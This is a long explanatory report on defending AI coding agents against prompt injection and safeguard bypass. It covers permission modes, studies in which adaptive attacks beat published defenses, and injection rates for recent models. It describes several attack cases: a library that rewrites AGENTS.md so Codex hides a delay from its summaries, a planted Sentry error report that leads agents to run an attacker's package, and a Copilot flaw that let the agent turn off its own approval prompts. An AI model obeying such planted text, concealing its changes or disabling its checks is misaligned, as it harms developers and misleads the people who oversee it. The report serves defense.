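# Securing AI coding agents against prompt injection and safeguard bypass

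## Coding agents, their permissions and prompt injection

A coding agent is a large language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until it finishes a task. Well-known examples are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) places agents, which arrived in 2024, in a third generation of AI programming tools, after tools that completed code as a programmer typed (from about 2020) and chat assistants (from around 2022).

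When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent opens whatever files look relevant, runs the test suite, installs a missing package and perhaps fetches a page of documentation. Unless something limits it, it does all this with the developer's own account, files and network connection. Other people wrote much of what it reads. Language models cannot reliably tell information from instructions, so a sentence in a stranger's README file can end up as a command on the developer's machine. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction.

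### One turn of the loop

The program around the model is the harness. The model itself only produces text. It cannot open a file or start a process; it can emit a structured request, a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness decides whether to carry the request out. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read: its own system instructions, the list of available tools, the project's instruction files (such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which hold guidance for the agent), the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.
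2. The model proposes a tool call, for instance to run the test suite.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and lets it through, asks for approval, or refuses.
4. The command runs, inside a sandbox if there is one. A sandbox is a set of limits, imposed by the operating system or a container, on the files, processes and network a command can reach.
5. The output enters the context and the harness calls the model again.

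Outside text enters at the first and last of these steps. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that developer prompts, workspace files and live external data all reach the model as a single stream of tokens, with no structural boundary between the trusted and untrusted parts.

Answers to approval prompts go through the same loop, and their effects can be unexpected. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user answers "No" with a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. A "No" without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. If the user adds a comment to a "Yes", the model receives it only after the action has run. Someone who answers "yes, but only in the test folder" has therefore approved the original command, even if it affects other folders.

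### Allow, ask and deny

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rules. An allow rule lets a tool run without approval, an ask rule prompts for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match regardless of how specific it is. If a deny rule covers every `aws` command, an allow rule for one harmless `aws` listing command has no effect, which can surprise people used to systems where the narrowest rule wins. A deny rule in either the user's or the project's settings also overrides an allow rule in the other.

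The harness enforces these rules, unlike anything written in a prompt or an instruction file. A line in CLAUDE.md telling the agent never to push to the main branch influences what the model attempts, but doesn't change what Claude Code permits. A deny rule can block the push, but only if it matches the shell command the agent uses.

Users can also attach hooks, which are scripts that run before a tool call and can block it. According to Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, a hook's approval does not override a deny or ask rule. Users can also install add-ons called mods, which can answer permission checks themselves. Deny rules always override other rules, but a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login.

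Codex has a similar scheme. OpenAI's *Rules* page, which still marked the feature as experimental in May 2026, lists three decisions, `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`, and Codex applies the most restrictive one that matches. But in Codex, `allow` means that the command runs *outside* the sandbox without a prompt. A command that stays inside the sandbox may need no rule, so an administrator who copies allow rules from Claude Code could unnecessarily let commands run outside it.

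A repository can include its own permission rules, which is convenient for teams but is also something attackers can exploit. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the developer accepts a trust dialog that lists them. It applies deny and ask rules without this step because they can only add restrictions. Codex loads project rules only after the user trusts the project's configuration folder.

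The agent must also be unable to change its own permission rules. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 (a CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability), in which the agent could write to the workspace settings file, which included the setting for automatic approval. Planted text could lead the agent to turn off its own approval prompts. The harness had not treated that setting as security-sensitive, and Microsoft's August 2025 patch required the user to enable it explicitly. Claude Code now has a list of protected paths, including its own configuration, the `.git` directory and shell startup files. An allow rule in a settings file cannot pre-approve writes to these paths. The default Codex sandbox makes `.git` and its own configuration folders read-only.

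### Interactive, automatic and non-interactive modes

Permission rules cover the tool calls that someone anticipated, and the permission mode determines who, if anyone, decides whether to allow the rest. The table is based on Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the summary of what runs without asking for approval in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood in June 2026.

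| Who decides | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Manual mode: reads run unasked; most edits, shell commands and network requests prompt | `on-request`: works freely inside the sandbox, asks before going beyond it. `untrusted`: asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| A second model | Auto mode: reads and most edits in the working directory run unreviewed; an action classifier judges most other calls | `auto_review`: a reviewer agent judges eligible requests that would otherwise go to the user |
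| Nobody present | `claude -p`: starts in Manual mode and refuses calls that need approval. `dontAsk`: refuses anything that would prompt | `codex exec` with a chosen sandbox. `never`: no prompts, sandbox limits still apply |
| Almost no checks | `bypassPermissions`: nearly everything runs, though deny rules still block | Full access: no sandbox and no approvals |

An action classifier is a model that checks each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, in place of a human approver. From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider start in auto mode, which uses such a classifier, unless a setting overrides it. In a default session, a person therefore no longer sees each shell command before it runs, although older advice often assumes so. An organization that depends on human review must configure it.

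By default, Codex relies more on its sandbox. Commands can write only inside the workspace and have no network access. The agent works without interruption within those limits and asks the user for approval to go beyond them.

Non-interactive runs matter most in build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, build or publish code. Nobody is present to approve calls during these runs. In `claude -p` runs, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval and continues, unless an allow rule, a hook or the calling program approves the call. Before version 2.1.302, this behavior was not uniform, and some of these runs could start in auto mode. A `claude -p` run also never shows the trust dialog. For people running the agent on code they did not write, Anthropic's guide lists flags that keep a repository's own settings, hooks and servers from loading. In November 2026, Anthropic added a setting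 that makes interactive terminal sessions refuse such calls and continue in the same way.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Maloyan and Namiot classify prompt injections by how the text reaches the agent. In a direct injection, the malicious instruction comes through the agent's main input, where the user's request normally goes. In an indirect injection, it is in outside material that the agent reads while working, such as a source file, an issue on a code-hosting site, a web page or the result of a tool call. Indirect injection is the usual concern with coding agents because attackers can rarely enter text in the main input and don't need to. The weakest attacker in their threat model can only post issues, pull requests and code comments or publish web pages.

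Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although the wording of the attacks can look alike. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and a third party's instructions are carried out with the user's authority. An approval prompt can stop an injection but not a jailbreak, because a jailbreaker will approve the action. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against jailbreaks, but it may do nothing against an injected instruction to read a configuration file or run a script, because developers routinely make the same requests and only the source is different.

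Liu and colleagues point out that a successful injection against a chatbot only produces text, which the user can read and reject. With an agent, the result is an action. To test this, they loaded a poisoned file of coding rules into five real codebases, gave the agent an ordinary task, and recorded which commands it executed. Across 314 attack texts, the success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102, both from 2025, so the results show that planted text can lead an agent to execute commands but provide little evidence of how often a current model would do so.

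### Three conditions that make an injection costly

An agent can follow a planted instruction without causing any loss. Serious harm generally requires that the agent reads text an outsider can write, has access worth abusing, and can change something or send something out.

A case that Maloyan and Namiot summarize has all three. An attacker files a GitHub issue containing hidden instructions. The developer's agent reads it through a tool server, an outside service that supplies the agent with data or actions, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The connection's access token also covers private repositories, and the agent's settings permit every read without asking the user, so the agent can fetch private material and publish it in a pull request. If the token had been limited to the one public repository, the agent could not have fetched anything private with it.

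Codex has a default safeguard for each condition. Its web search limits exposure to untrusted text by returning results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This doesn't remove the exposure, and OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. The cloud version limits valuable access by providing secrets during environment setup and removing them before the agent starts work. Codex limits sending by turning off network access for commands by default.

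In Claude Code, a server-side check scans untrusted text in tool results for suspicious content before the model reads it. Read-deny rules limit the agent's access to sensitive data, but they cover only the built-in file tools and the shell commands Claude Code recognizes, so a Python script that opens a file itself bypasses them. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for restricting every process a shell command starts. Approval prompts and the action classifier mostly apply to actions that make changes or send data.

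Some of the conditions are harder to remove than others. An agent that reads nothing written by outsiders can hardly work on a project with dependencies, and one that changes nothing can only give advice. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could succeed even without terminal access, by placing malicious calls in source files that the developer would later run. Access is often the easiest condition to remove, because a task such as fixing a test rarely requires a production credential.

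### A harmless injection, step by step

Suppose a developer clones an unfamiliar repository and asks the agent to fix a failing test. One of the project's documentation files contains an instruction for any automated assistant to create an empty marker file in the project folder before doing anything else. The developer did not ask for this file.

The agent first has to read the injected sentence. Claude Code's Manual mode and the Codex default both allow file reads inside the project without approval, so only a deny rule covering that document would block the read. If the sentence is in an instruction file, the harness loads it into the context automatically, so the agent makes no read request that could be refused.

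The model may then recognize that the request has nothing to do with the test and ignore it. If it complies, it proposes a tool call, and the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows an approval prompt for the new file, and an attentive developer selects "No". If the developer adds a comment to that "No", the model continues working with the planted sentence still in its context, so it may try again.

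In auto mode, the model can create the marker file without any check if it uses the file-editing tool, because ordinary edits in the working directory skip the classifier. The classifier would review a shell command that created the file, but by default it allows local file operations in the working directory. Codex in its default setting also creates the file, because the write stays inside the workspace and automatic review covers only actions that already need approval. The current defaults of both products therefore don't stop this injection. They allow such an edit because of its location, and agents normally create files in the project folder.

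Stricter settings, such as a read-only Codex sandbox or a `claude -p` run with no rule that allows edits, would block the write. But a pipeline job meant to repair tests needs to edit files, and a broad allow rule for edits would also permit writing the marker.

The last chance to catch an injected command is after it has run. OpenAI advises developers to start from a clean `git status` and review the diff, where an unexplained new file, such as a marker file, is easy to spot. The diff would not show that an injected command had read a credential and sent it elsewhere.

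## Why the model cannot be trusted to ignore planted instructions

The planted sentence in the marker-file example would have done nothing if the model had ignored it. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and their current models do so far more often than the models of 2025 did. But nobody has shown that a model will ignore them every time, and the difficulty starts with how a language model processes text.

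### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The harness adds labels to help the model tell where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, but the labels are tokens too. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training teaches the model to give the labels weight, but no separate mechanism prevents a sentence in a tool result from having the same effect as a sentence from the user.

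Training the model to take instructions only from the user is not enough, because a coding agent has to act on much of what it reads. It may learn from a README that the tests need a running database, from an error message which command installs a missing package, and from the issue it is fixing what the code should do instead. Developers want the agent to act on all of this. If an attacker writes that a setup script must run before the tests, an honest maintainer might have written the same sentence, and the model often can't tell the difference. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that the ability to understand and follow ordinary language makes these models both useful and vulnerable.

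### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have faced a similar problem before. A shop's website might look up a customer by taking the name typed into a form and pasting it into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it. Programmers prevent this with a parameterized query, which is a command with a placeholder for the name. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, never as part of the command, so this works for any input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

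David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison suggests that both must have the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterized query keeps them apart. A language model handles all its input the same way, so it has no such separation to maintain. Maloyan and Namiot agree. SQL injection has a known architectural fix, and a program can detect it from syntax. They know of no such fix for prompt injection, detection is probabilistic, and an attacker can reword a request without limit.

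Researchers have tried to make models separate instructions from data. One method, StruQ, puts them in different parts of the model's input and trains the model to obey only the instruction part. Maloyan and Namiot report that fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded against it when attackers didn't use an optimization program to improve them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did use one and succeeded in every case they tested, mostly with texts that imitated system instructions. StruQ's input format separates instructions from data, but the model respects that separation only because of its training, which did not generalize to unfamiliar attacks.

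David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so they can only make attacks less likely and limit what those attacks can do. For a coding agent, the worst case to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an organization cannot accept the remaining risk, David C says, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

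David C argues from how current models work that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection. Maloyan and Namiot list models with separate pathways for instructions and data as an open research problem. Engineers can also separate the two outside the model, by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. But even a known fix takes time to spread. SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches.

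### What model-level defenses improve

Developers of model-level defenses usually test them on a fixed set of known attacks, which can make a weak defense look strong. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which are revised against the particular defense under test. In their automated attacks, a program writes a batch of attack texts, scores them by how the target responds, and uses the best to write the next batch. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

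"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, which for prompt injection means the model carries out the injected instruction. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90% for most of the defenses.

The easiest defenses to add change the prompt and leave the model as it is. Microsoft's Spotlighting surrounds or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with built-in injection attacks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search that adapted its attacks to each defense succeeded more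 than 95% of the time against both. One text that defeated Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a required first step of the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help.

Developers can also train the model to follow an order of authority, usually called an instruction hierarchy, that puts system instructions first, the user's instructions second, and text from tools and other outside sources last. Maloyan and Namiot find that this reduces attacks without eliminating them. They cite Anthropic's own figure that Claude 3.7, an older model, blocked 88% of injections, and they expect adaptive attacks to succeed more often than that figure implies. A hierarchy also only determines which instruction wins when two conflict, so it doesn't stop a planted step that appears to serve the user's task.

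Another weakness of training on example attacks is that the model may learn to resist only those examples. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training produced robustness only if it kept generating new attacks against the model as the model changed. Even then, the classifiers resisted only the types of attack used in training.

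Input filters are separate models, usually small ones, that read incoming text and block what looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues got past three filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks did not look hostile. One presented deleting a file as a company's record-keeping rule, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of legitimate text. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always find another wording. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks and easy to add.

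A more elaborate check, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from something the agent read rather than from the user. The adaptive search defeated this check 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time when it did know. The check missed planted instructions that took effect only in the first run.

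### Adding security instructions to the prompt

Anyone who controls an agent's system prompt can add security instructions to it. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. In its method, a language model condenses known attacks, or recordings of an agent complying with them, into a policy of at most 10,000 characters. The policy lists warning signs, such as particular commands and file paths, and tells the agent to refuse harmful requests. It stays in the system prompt for the whole session.

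The method was tested with six language models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. Without protection, 67.4% of the harmful execution tasks succeeded. A general policy covering every type of attack in the benchmark reduced this to 43.6%, stopping roughly a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Llama Guard 3, an input filter with eight billion parameters, did about as well at 42.7%, but it has to run as a second model. A policy devoted to a single type of attack reduced the rate to 14.5%, but an operator can only use such a policy if they know in advance which type of attack to expect.

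Some of the attacks failed because the model made mistakes in carrying them out. With one of the general policies, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests, yet just 7.4% succeeded, because most of its attempts went wrong. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model lacked the skill to carry out the attack, and a more capable model might complete it.

With the policies in place, the models refused an average of 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. Policies based on recorded failures were less predictable, and one of them led one model to refuse 16.3% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues measured only refusals, so their results don't show whether the agents still completed the tasks as well as before.

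The study is indirect evidence about prompt injection because the harmful requests came through the user's channel, and Wu and colleagues make no claim about instructions planted in project files. They also didn't test attacks designed to defeat a specific policy. When they reworded the requests with a standard jailbreak technique, one of the general policies let 47.8% through, compared with 43.2% for Llama Guard 3. A security policy in the system prompt takes little effort and seems worth adding, but like a line in CLAUDE.md, it is guidance that the harness does not enforce.

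### How far the adaptive results reach

The adaptive attacks show that these defenses can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how often the defenses would fail in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a large computing budget, and their attack program could see each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Someone who posts an issue on a stranger's project gets no such feedback, but can install the same coding agent, test attacks on a copy of the project and post only a text that worked.

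The attacker may not need much automation either. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defense's original tests, which differ. Many of the twelve defenses are also research prototypes, so their failure does not show how often attacks would succeed against a 2026 model that its developer has trained to resist injection.

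The January 2026 review by Maloyan and Namiot is much broader, covering 78 studies. They report that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defenses, and that of 18 defenses, most stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. They did not repeat the experiments. The studies they pool differ in tasks, models and definitions of success, and some of the models are old, so the combined figures don't describe any agent a developer could install today.

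The review by Maloyan and Namiot has several inconsistencies. It counts 18 defenses in its abstract but 12 in its introduction. Its conclusion says that 85% of attacks compromise *at least one* major platform, which is much easier than compromising a particular platform 85% of the time. One of its tables cites Nasr and colleagues for figures of 89% for PIGuard and 78% for Model Armor, but they report 71% and more than 90%. The original experiments still support the general finding that adaptive attacks beat most published defenses, but 85% is not a sound estimate of the risk for any particular agent.

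### Injection rates for recent models

A system card, published with a new model, describes how the developer tested it. Anthropic's cards include prompt injection success rates by number of attempts. The table uses figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 card, and the passage of the Opus 5 card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

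| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer joint benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer joint benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
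| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer joint benchmark | not given | 20.0% at 15 |

Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks that work across many settings. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. Attacks that work widely are a demanding test, but they differ from attacks refined specifically against Opus 5.

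These figures support the view that models have improved greatly. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 less than half as often as against Opus 4.8. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's earlier results, reports an even larger change. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.43% for Mythos Preview. In a web browser without added safeguards, it fell from 80% to under 1%. The choice of model also matters. Attacks were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, although that comparison comes from Anthropic, on a benchmark it helped to build.

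The case for trusting the model is strongest for browsers, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder covered this result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent will meet, up to about 2.3% of those could still be vulnerable at the usual 95% confidence level, and attackers don't choose scenarios at random.

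The 0% for Opus 4.6 on coding is encouraging, but it came from a constrained environment. The same model was much easier to hijack through a graphical interface, so the coding rate may not apply to an agent that also operates a browser. Newer models aren't always more resistant. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding when Anthropic tested it against an adaptive attacker. OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for the preceding model. If that score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, and OpenAI already knew these attacks.

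Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. In the same tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, so better resistance to injection doesn't necessarily mean better resistance to misuse by the user.

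The July 2026 comparison with Opus 5 does not cover GPT-6 Astra, or Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these two Claude models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Injection rates measured in tests may be misleading for the same reason.

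The developers don't claim a complete fix. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behavior is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). This is consistent with the low attack success rates in the system cards, because a model that resists nearly every attack in a test may still fail to resist the next one.

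### From one attempt to many

Anthropic once reported a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the figure as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The effect of repetition is one reason to agree. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

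1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a success rate of *p* = 1% per attempt and *n* = 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It passes one half at the 69th attempt.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't affect the next, which is rarely true in practice. If they were independent, the single-attempt rate of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 would imply about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the reported figures were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 3.0% after 15 attempts, and the reported figure was 2.0%.

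The formula probably gives too high a result because the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. Its average success rate is 1%, but repeating it 100 times in each scenario still compromises only that one scenario. The same overestimate occurs whenever the probability of success varies between scenarios but stays the same from one attempt to the next.

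The formula can err in the opposite direction when an attacker learns from failures. In the loop Nasr and colleagues used, later attempts are better than earlier ones, so a calculation based on the first attempt's success rate can be far too low. The formula shows how quickly a small rate can add up, but a security team shouldn't treat its result as an upper limit.

Attempts on different victims are correlated because many developers use the same model in the same harness. Once an attacker finds an injection that works on one developer, it is likely to work on others. The risk to other developers then depends on the success rate of that particular injection, which may be much higher than the average in a system card.

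If 10,000 agent sessions read a planted text and each has a 0.2% chance of being compromised by it, the expected number of compromised sessions is 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Text in a popular package could reach that many sessions without further work by the attacker.

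## Finding every place an outsider can write to the agent

A stranger's text can reach a coding agent through many sources, including popular packages and less obvious ones such as the error reports a website sends to its developers or a plugin that updates itself in the background. A team needs a list of these sources before it can choose defenses. For each source, the list should record who can write to it, whether it loads automatically, and what authority the agent has when reading it.

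### Making the inventory

The search starts with everything the harness loads before the user types a request, including the instruction files in the project and in the developer's home folder, the installed plugins, and the descriptions of the tools each tool server offers. The server's operator writes those descriptions, so connecting a server puts the operator's text in the agent's context even if the agent never calls the server. The search then covers what the agent reads while it works: source files, package code, test output, logs, issues and web pages. Reading transcripts of a few recent sessions can reveal sources that nobody remembered.

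The list of writers is easy to get wrong because people tend to name those who are supposed to write to a source and miss others who can. For example, maintainers write AGENTS.md, but any program that runs in the project folder can write it too. Similarly, an outsider may be able to send error reports that look the same as those from a shop's own website. A team can check the list by tracing each source back, asking who can change it and then who can change whatever changes it.

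Automatic loading matters because the attacker doesn't have to wait for the developer to ask about something that leads the agent to the malicious text. Automatic loading also includes text that starts the agent, such as a new issue that triggers a pipeline job.

The authority entry should list everything a command started by the agent could reach at that moment, even if the task needs almost none of it. This covers files, environment variables, command-line tools with a saved login, tool server tokens, the network, and any storage shared with other jobs. If two agents with different access read the same source, it should have two rows.

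For each row, a team can then remove the source, restrict who can write to it, load it only after someone has reviewed it, or have the agent read it in a session without secrets. Every option sacrifices some of the convenience that led people to connect the source.

The table covers an invented project, an online shop whose code is public on GitHub. Two maintainers run a coding agent on their laptops, with one marketplace plugin and a tool server for Sentry, a service that collects error reports. A second agent runs in a pipeline job and labels new issues.

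| Source | Who can write to it | Loads automatically? | Agent's authority at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | The maintainers, and any program that runs in the project folder | Yes | Developer's account |
| Source code and documentation | The maintainers, and outside contributors once a maintainer merges or checks out their work | No | Developer's account |
| Packages | Each package's publisher, and anyone who takes over the publisher's account | Install scripts may run without the model reading them | Developer's account |
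| Error reports | Anyone who copies the public key from the shop's website | No, only when a developer asks about errors | Developer's account and the Sentry token |
| Plugin | Whoever controls the plugin's repository | Yes, and it may update in the background | Developer's account |
| Web pages | Anyone | No | Developer's account |
| New issues | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes, each new issue starts the job | The job's repository token, the model's API key, and a cache shared with the release job |

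Most entries in the last column are "Developer's account" because nobody on this project has set up a sandbox. The maintainers should deal with new issues first, since any stranger can start the agent that handles them, and that agent shares storage with the job that publishes releases.

### Instruction files and dependencies

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a package rewrote the guidance an agent received. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their flaws, wrote a malicious library and used it in a small Go program that printed a greeting. They gave the project to Codex in an isolated container, with the agent's internet access turned off, and asked it to change the greeting.

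When the build step ran the library, the library checked whether it was inside Codex and, if so, wrote its own AGENTS.md. The new file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of the agent's summaries. Codex obeyed and also added a code comment asking any model that summarized the pull request not to mention the delay. The library did not write the file in an ordinary development environment, so a developer who tried the package by hand would have noticed nothing. Turning off internet access didn't help, because the change could leave the container in the pull request.

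According to the AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. This conclusion has considerable merit. NVIDIA itself says the attacker must already have code running in the build, and that code could have edited the program directly. The finished program also includes the library, which could have caused the delay without any agent.

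OpenAI's answer doesn't cover code review or what happens after it. An agent can tailor a malicious change to the existing code and submit it under a description of the work the developer requested. The change then stays in the project after someone removes the library. An agent on a laptop may also have an open tool-server connection that the library's own code would have trouble using. The extra risk is small if the library would run in production with full access anyway, but larger for a package used only in testing, which would otherwise never reach production.

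A permission rule against editing AGENTS.md would not have prevented this, because the package wrote the file during the build and the harness could check only the build command. Maintainer review of changes to instruction files would not have caught it either, because the new file was never committed. One fix is to make these files read-only for build processes. Another is to restore the committed version after the build and start a fresh session. Either fix can break tools that legitimately generate instruction files, and a fresh session also loses the agent's earlier work.

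NVIDIA also recommends monitoring for unexpected changes to these files and pinning dependencies to exact versions. Pinning blocks malicious updates, but it also blocks security fixes until someone changes the pinned version, and it doesn't help if that version was already malicious when the team chose it. Some of NVIDIA's other advice involves its own products, the garak scanner and NeMo Guardrails.

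A contributor's branch can contain an instruction file too. If a maintainer checks out the branch and starts an agent there, the agent gives the contributor's instructions the same authority as the maintainer's. The maintainer can read the instruction files first, which takes a minute or two. Opening the branch in a disposable container without credentials is safer, but any test that needs a real service will fail.

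### Tool servers and the error report anyone can file

Outsiders can write to an error tracker, though most developers would think of it as an internal system. Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed this in June 2026. A website that uses the error tracker Sentry contains a public key, called a DSN, that lets each visitor's browser report errors. Sentry's documentation describes the key as safe to publish because it can only be used to submit reports, not to read them. But anyone who copies the key can submit a report containing text they choose.

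Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains how an agent comes to follow instructions planted in a bug report. A developer asks the agent to look into recent errors, and the agent fetches them through Sentry's tool server. The planted report includes what looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. The agent follows the advice and runs a package chosen by the attacker, with the developer's privileges. The demonstration used a harmless package that Tenet controlled.

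A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI 程式開發工具 Claude Code 遭「代理劫持」 數千企業資料恐外洩* (2026), puts the attack's success rate at 85% across more than 100 targets. Tenet's own summary, however, states that "100+ agents" acted on injected errors in controlled testing, so its figure counts successes rather than targets. TechSpective (2026), introducing an interview with Tenet's Barak Sternberg, likewise reports that agents at more than 100 organizations acted on the error.

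The two versions can't both be right about the same test. If Tenet tried just over 100 targets and succeeded with 85%, fewer than 90 agents acted. If more than 100 agents acted at that rate, Tenet tried about 120 targets or more. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes the successes as companies' agents running the test package. A count of package runs would miss any agent that read the report and ignored it, so it can't give a success rate unless Tenet also knew how many agents had read the report. The study is good evidence that the attack worked at many organizations, but the 85% is too uncertain to use in a risk estimate.

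Tenet's figure of 2,388 exposed organizations counts those whose Sentry keys it found in public, where Sentry expects those keys to be. An organization is at risk only if it also connects an agent to Sentry and lets that agent run commands, and the count doesn't show how many do. Tenet also sells a security control of its own, so it has a commercial interest in asserting that the attack is "invisible to every security control."

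Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3. Sentry added a content filter, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. 商傳媒 reports that Sentry called the flaw technically impossible to defend against. Sentry's view is understandable, because its service has to accept error reports from strangers' browsers.

The team using the agent has more options than Sentry does. It can disconnect the tool server and have developers paste in the errors they want fixed. This takes time on every bug and helps only if developers read what they paste. It can restrict who can write to the agent by passing along only errors from the company's own servers, which submit them under a key that never appears on the website, but then the agent won't see the browser errors that a shop most wants to fix. Or it can let the agent read all the errors, but in a session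 that cannot run commands or reach credentials. The agent can still explain the likely cause, and a developer or a separate session can fix the bug.

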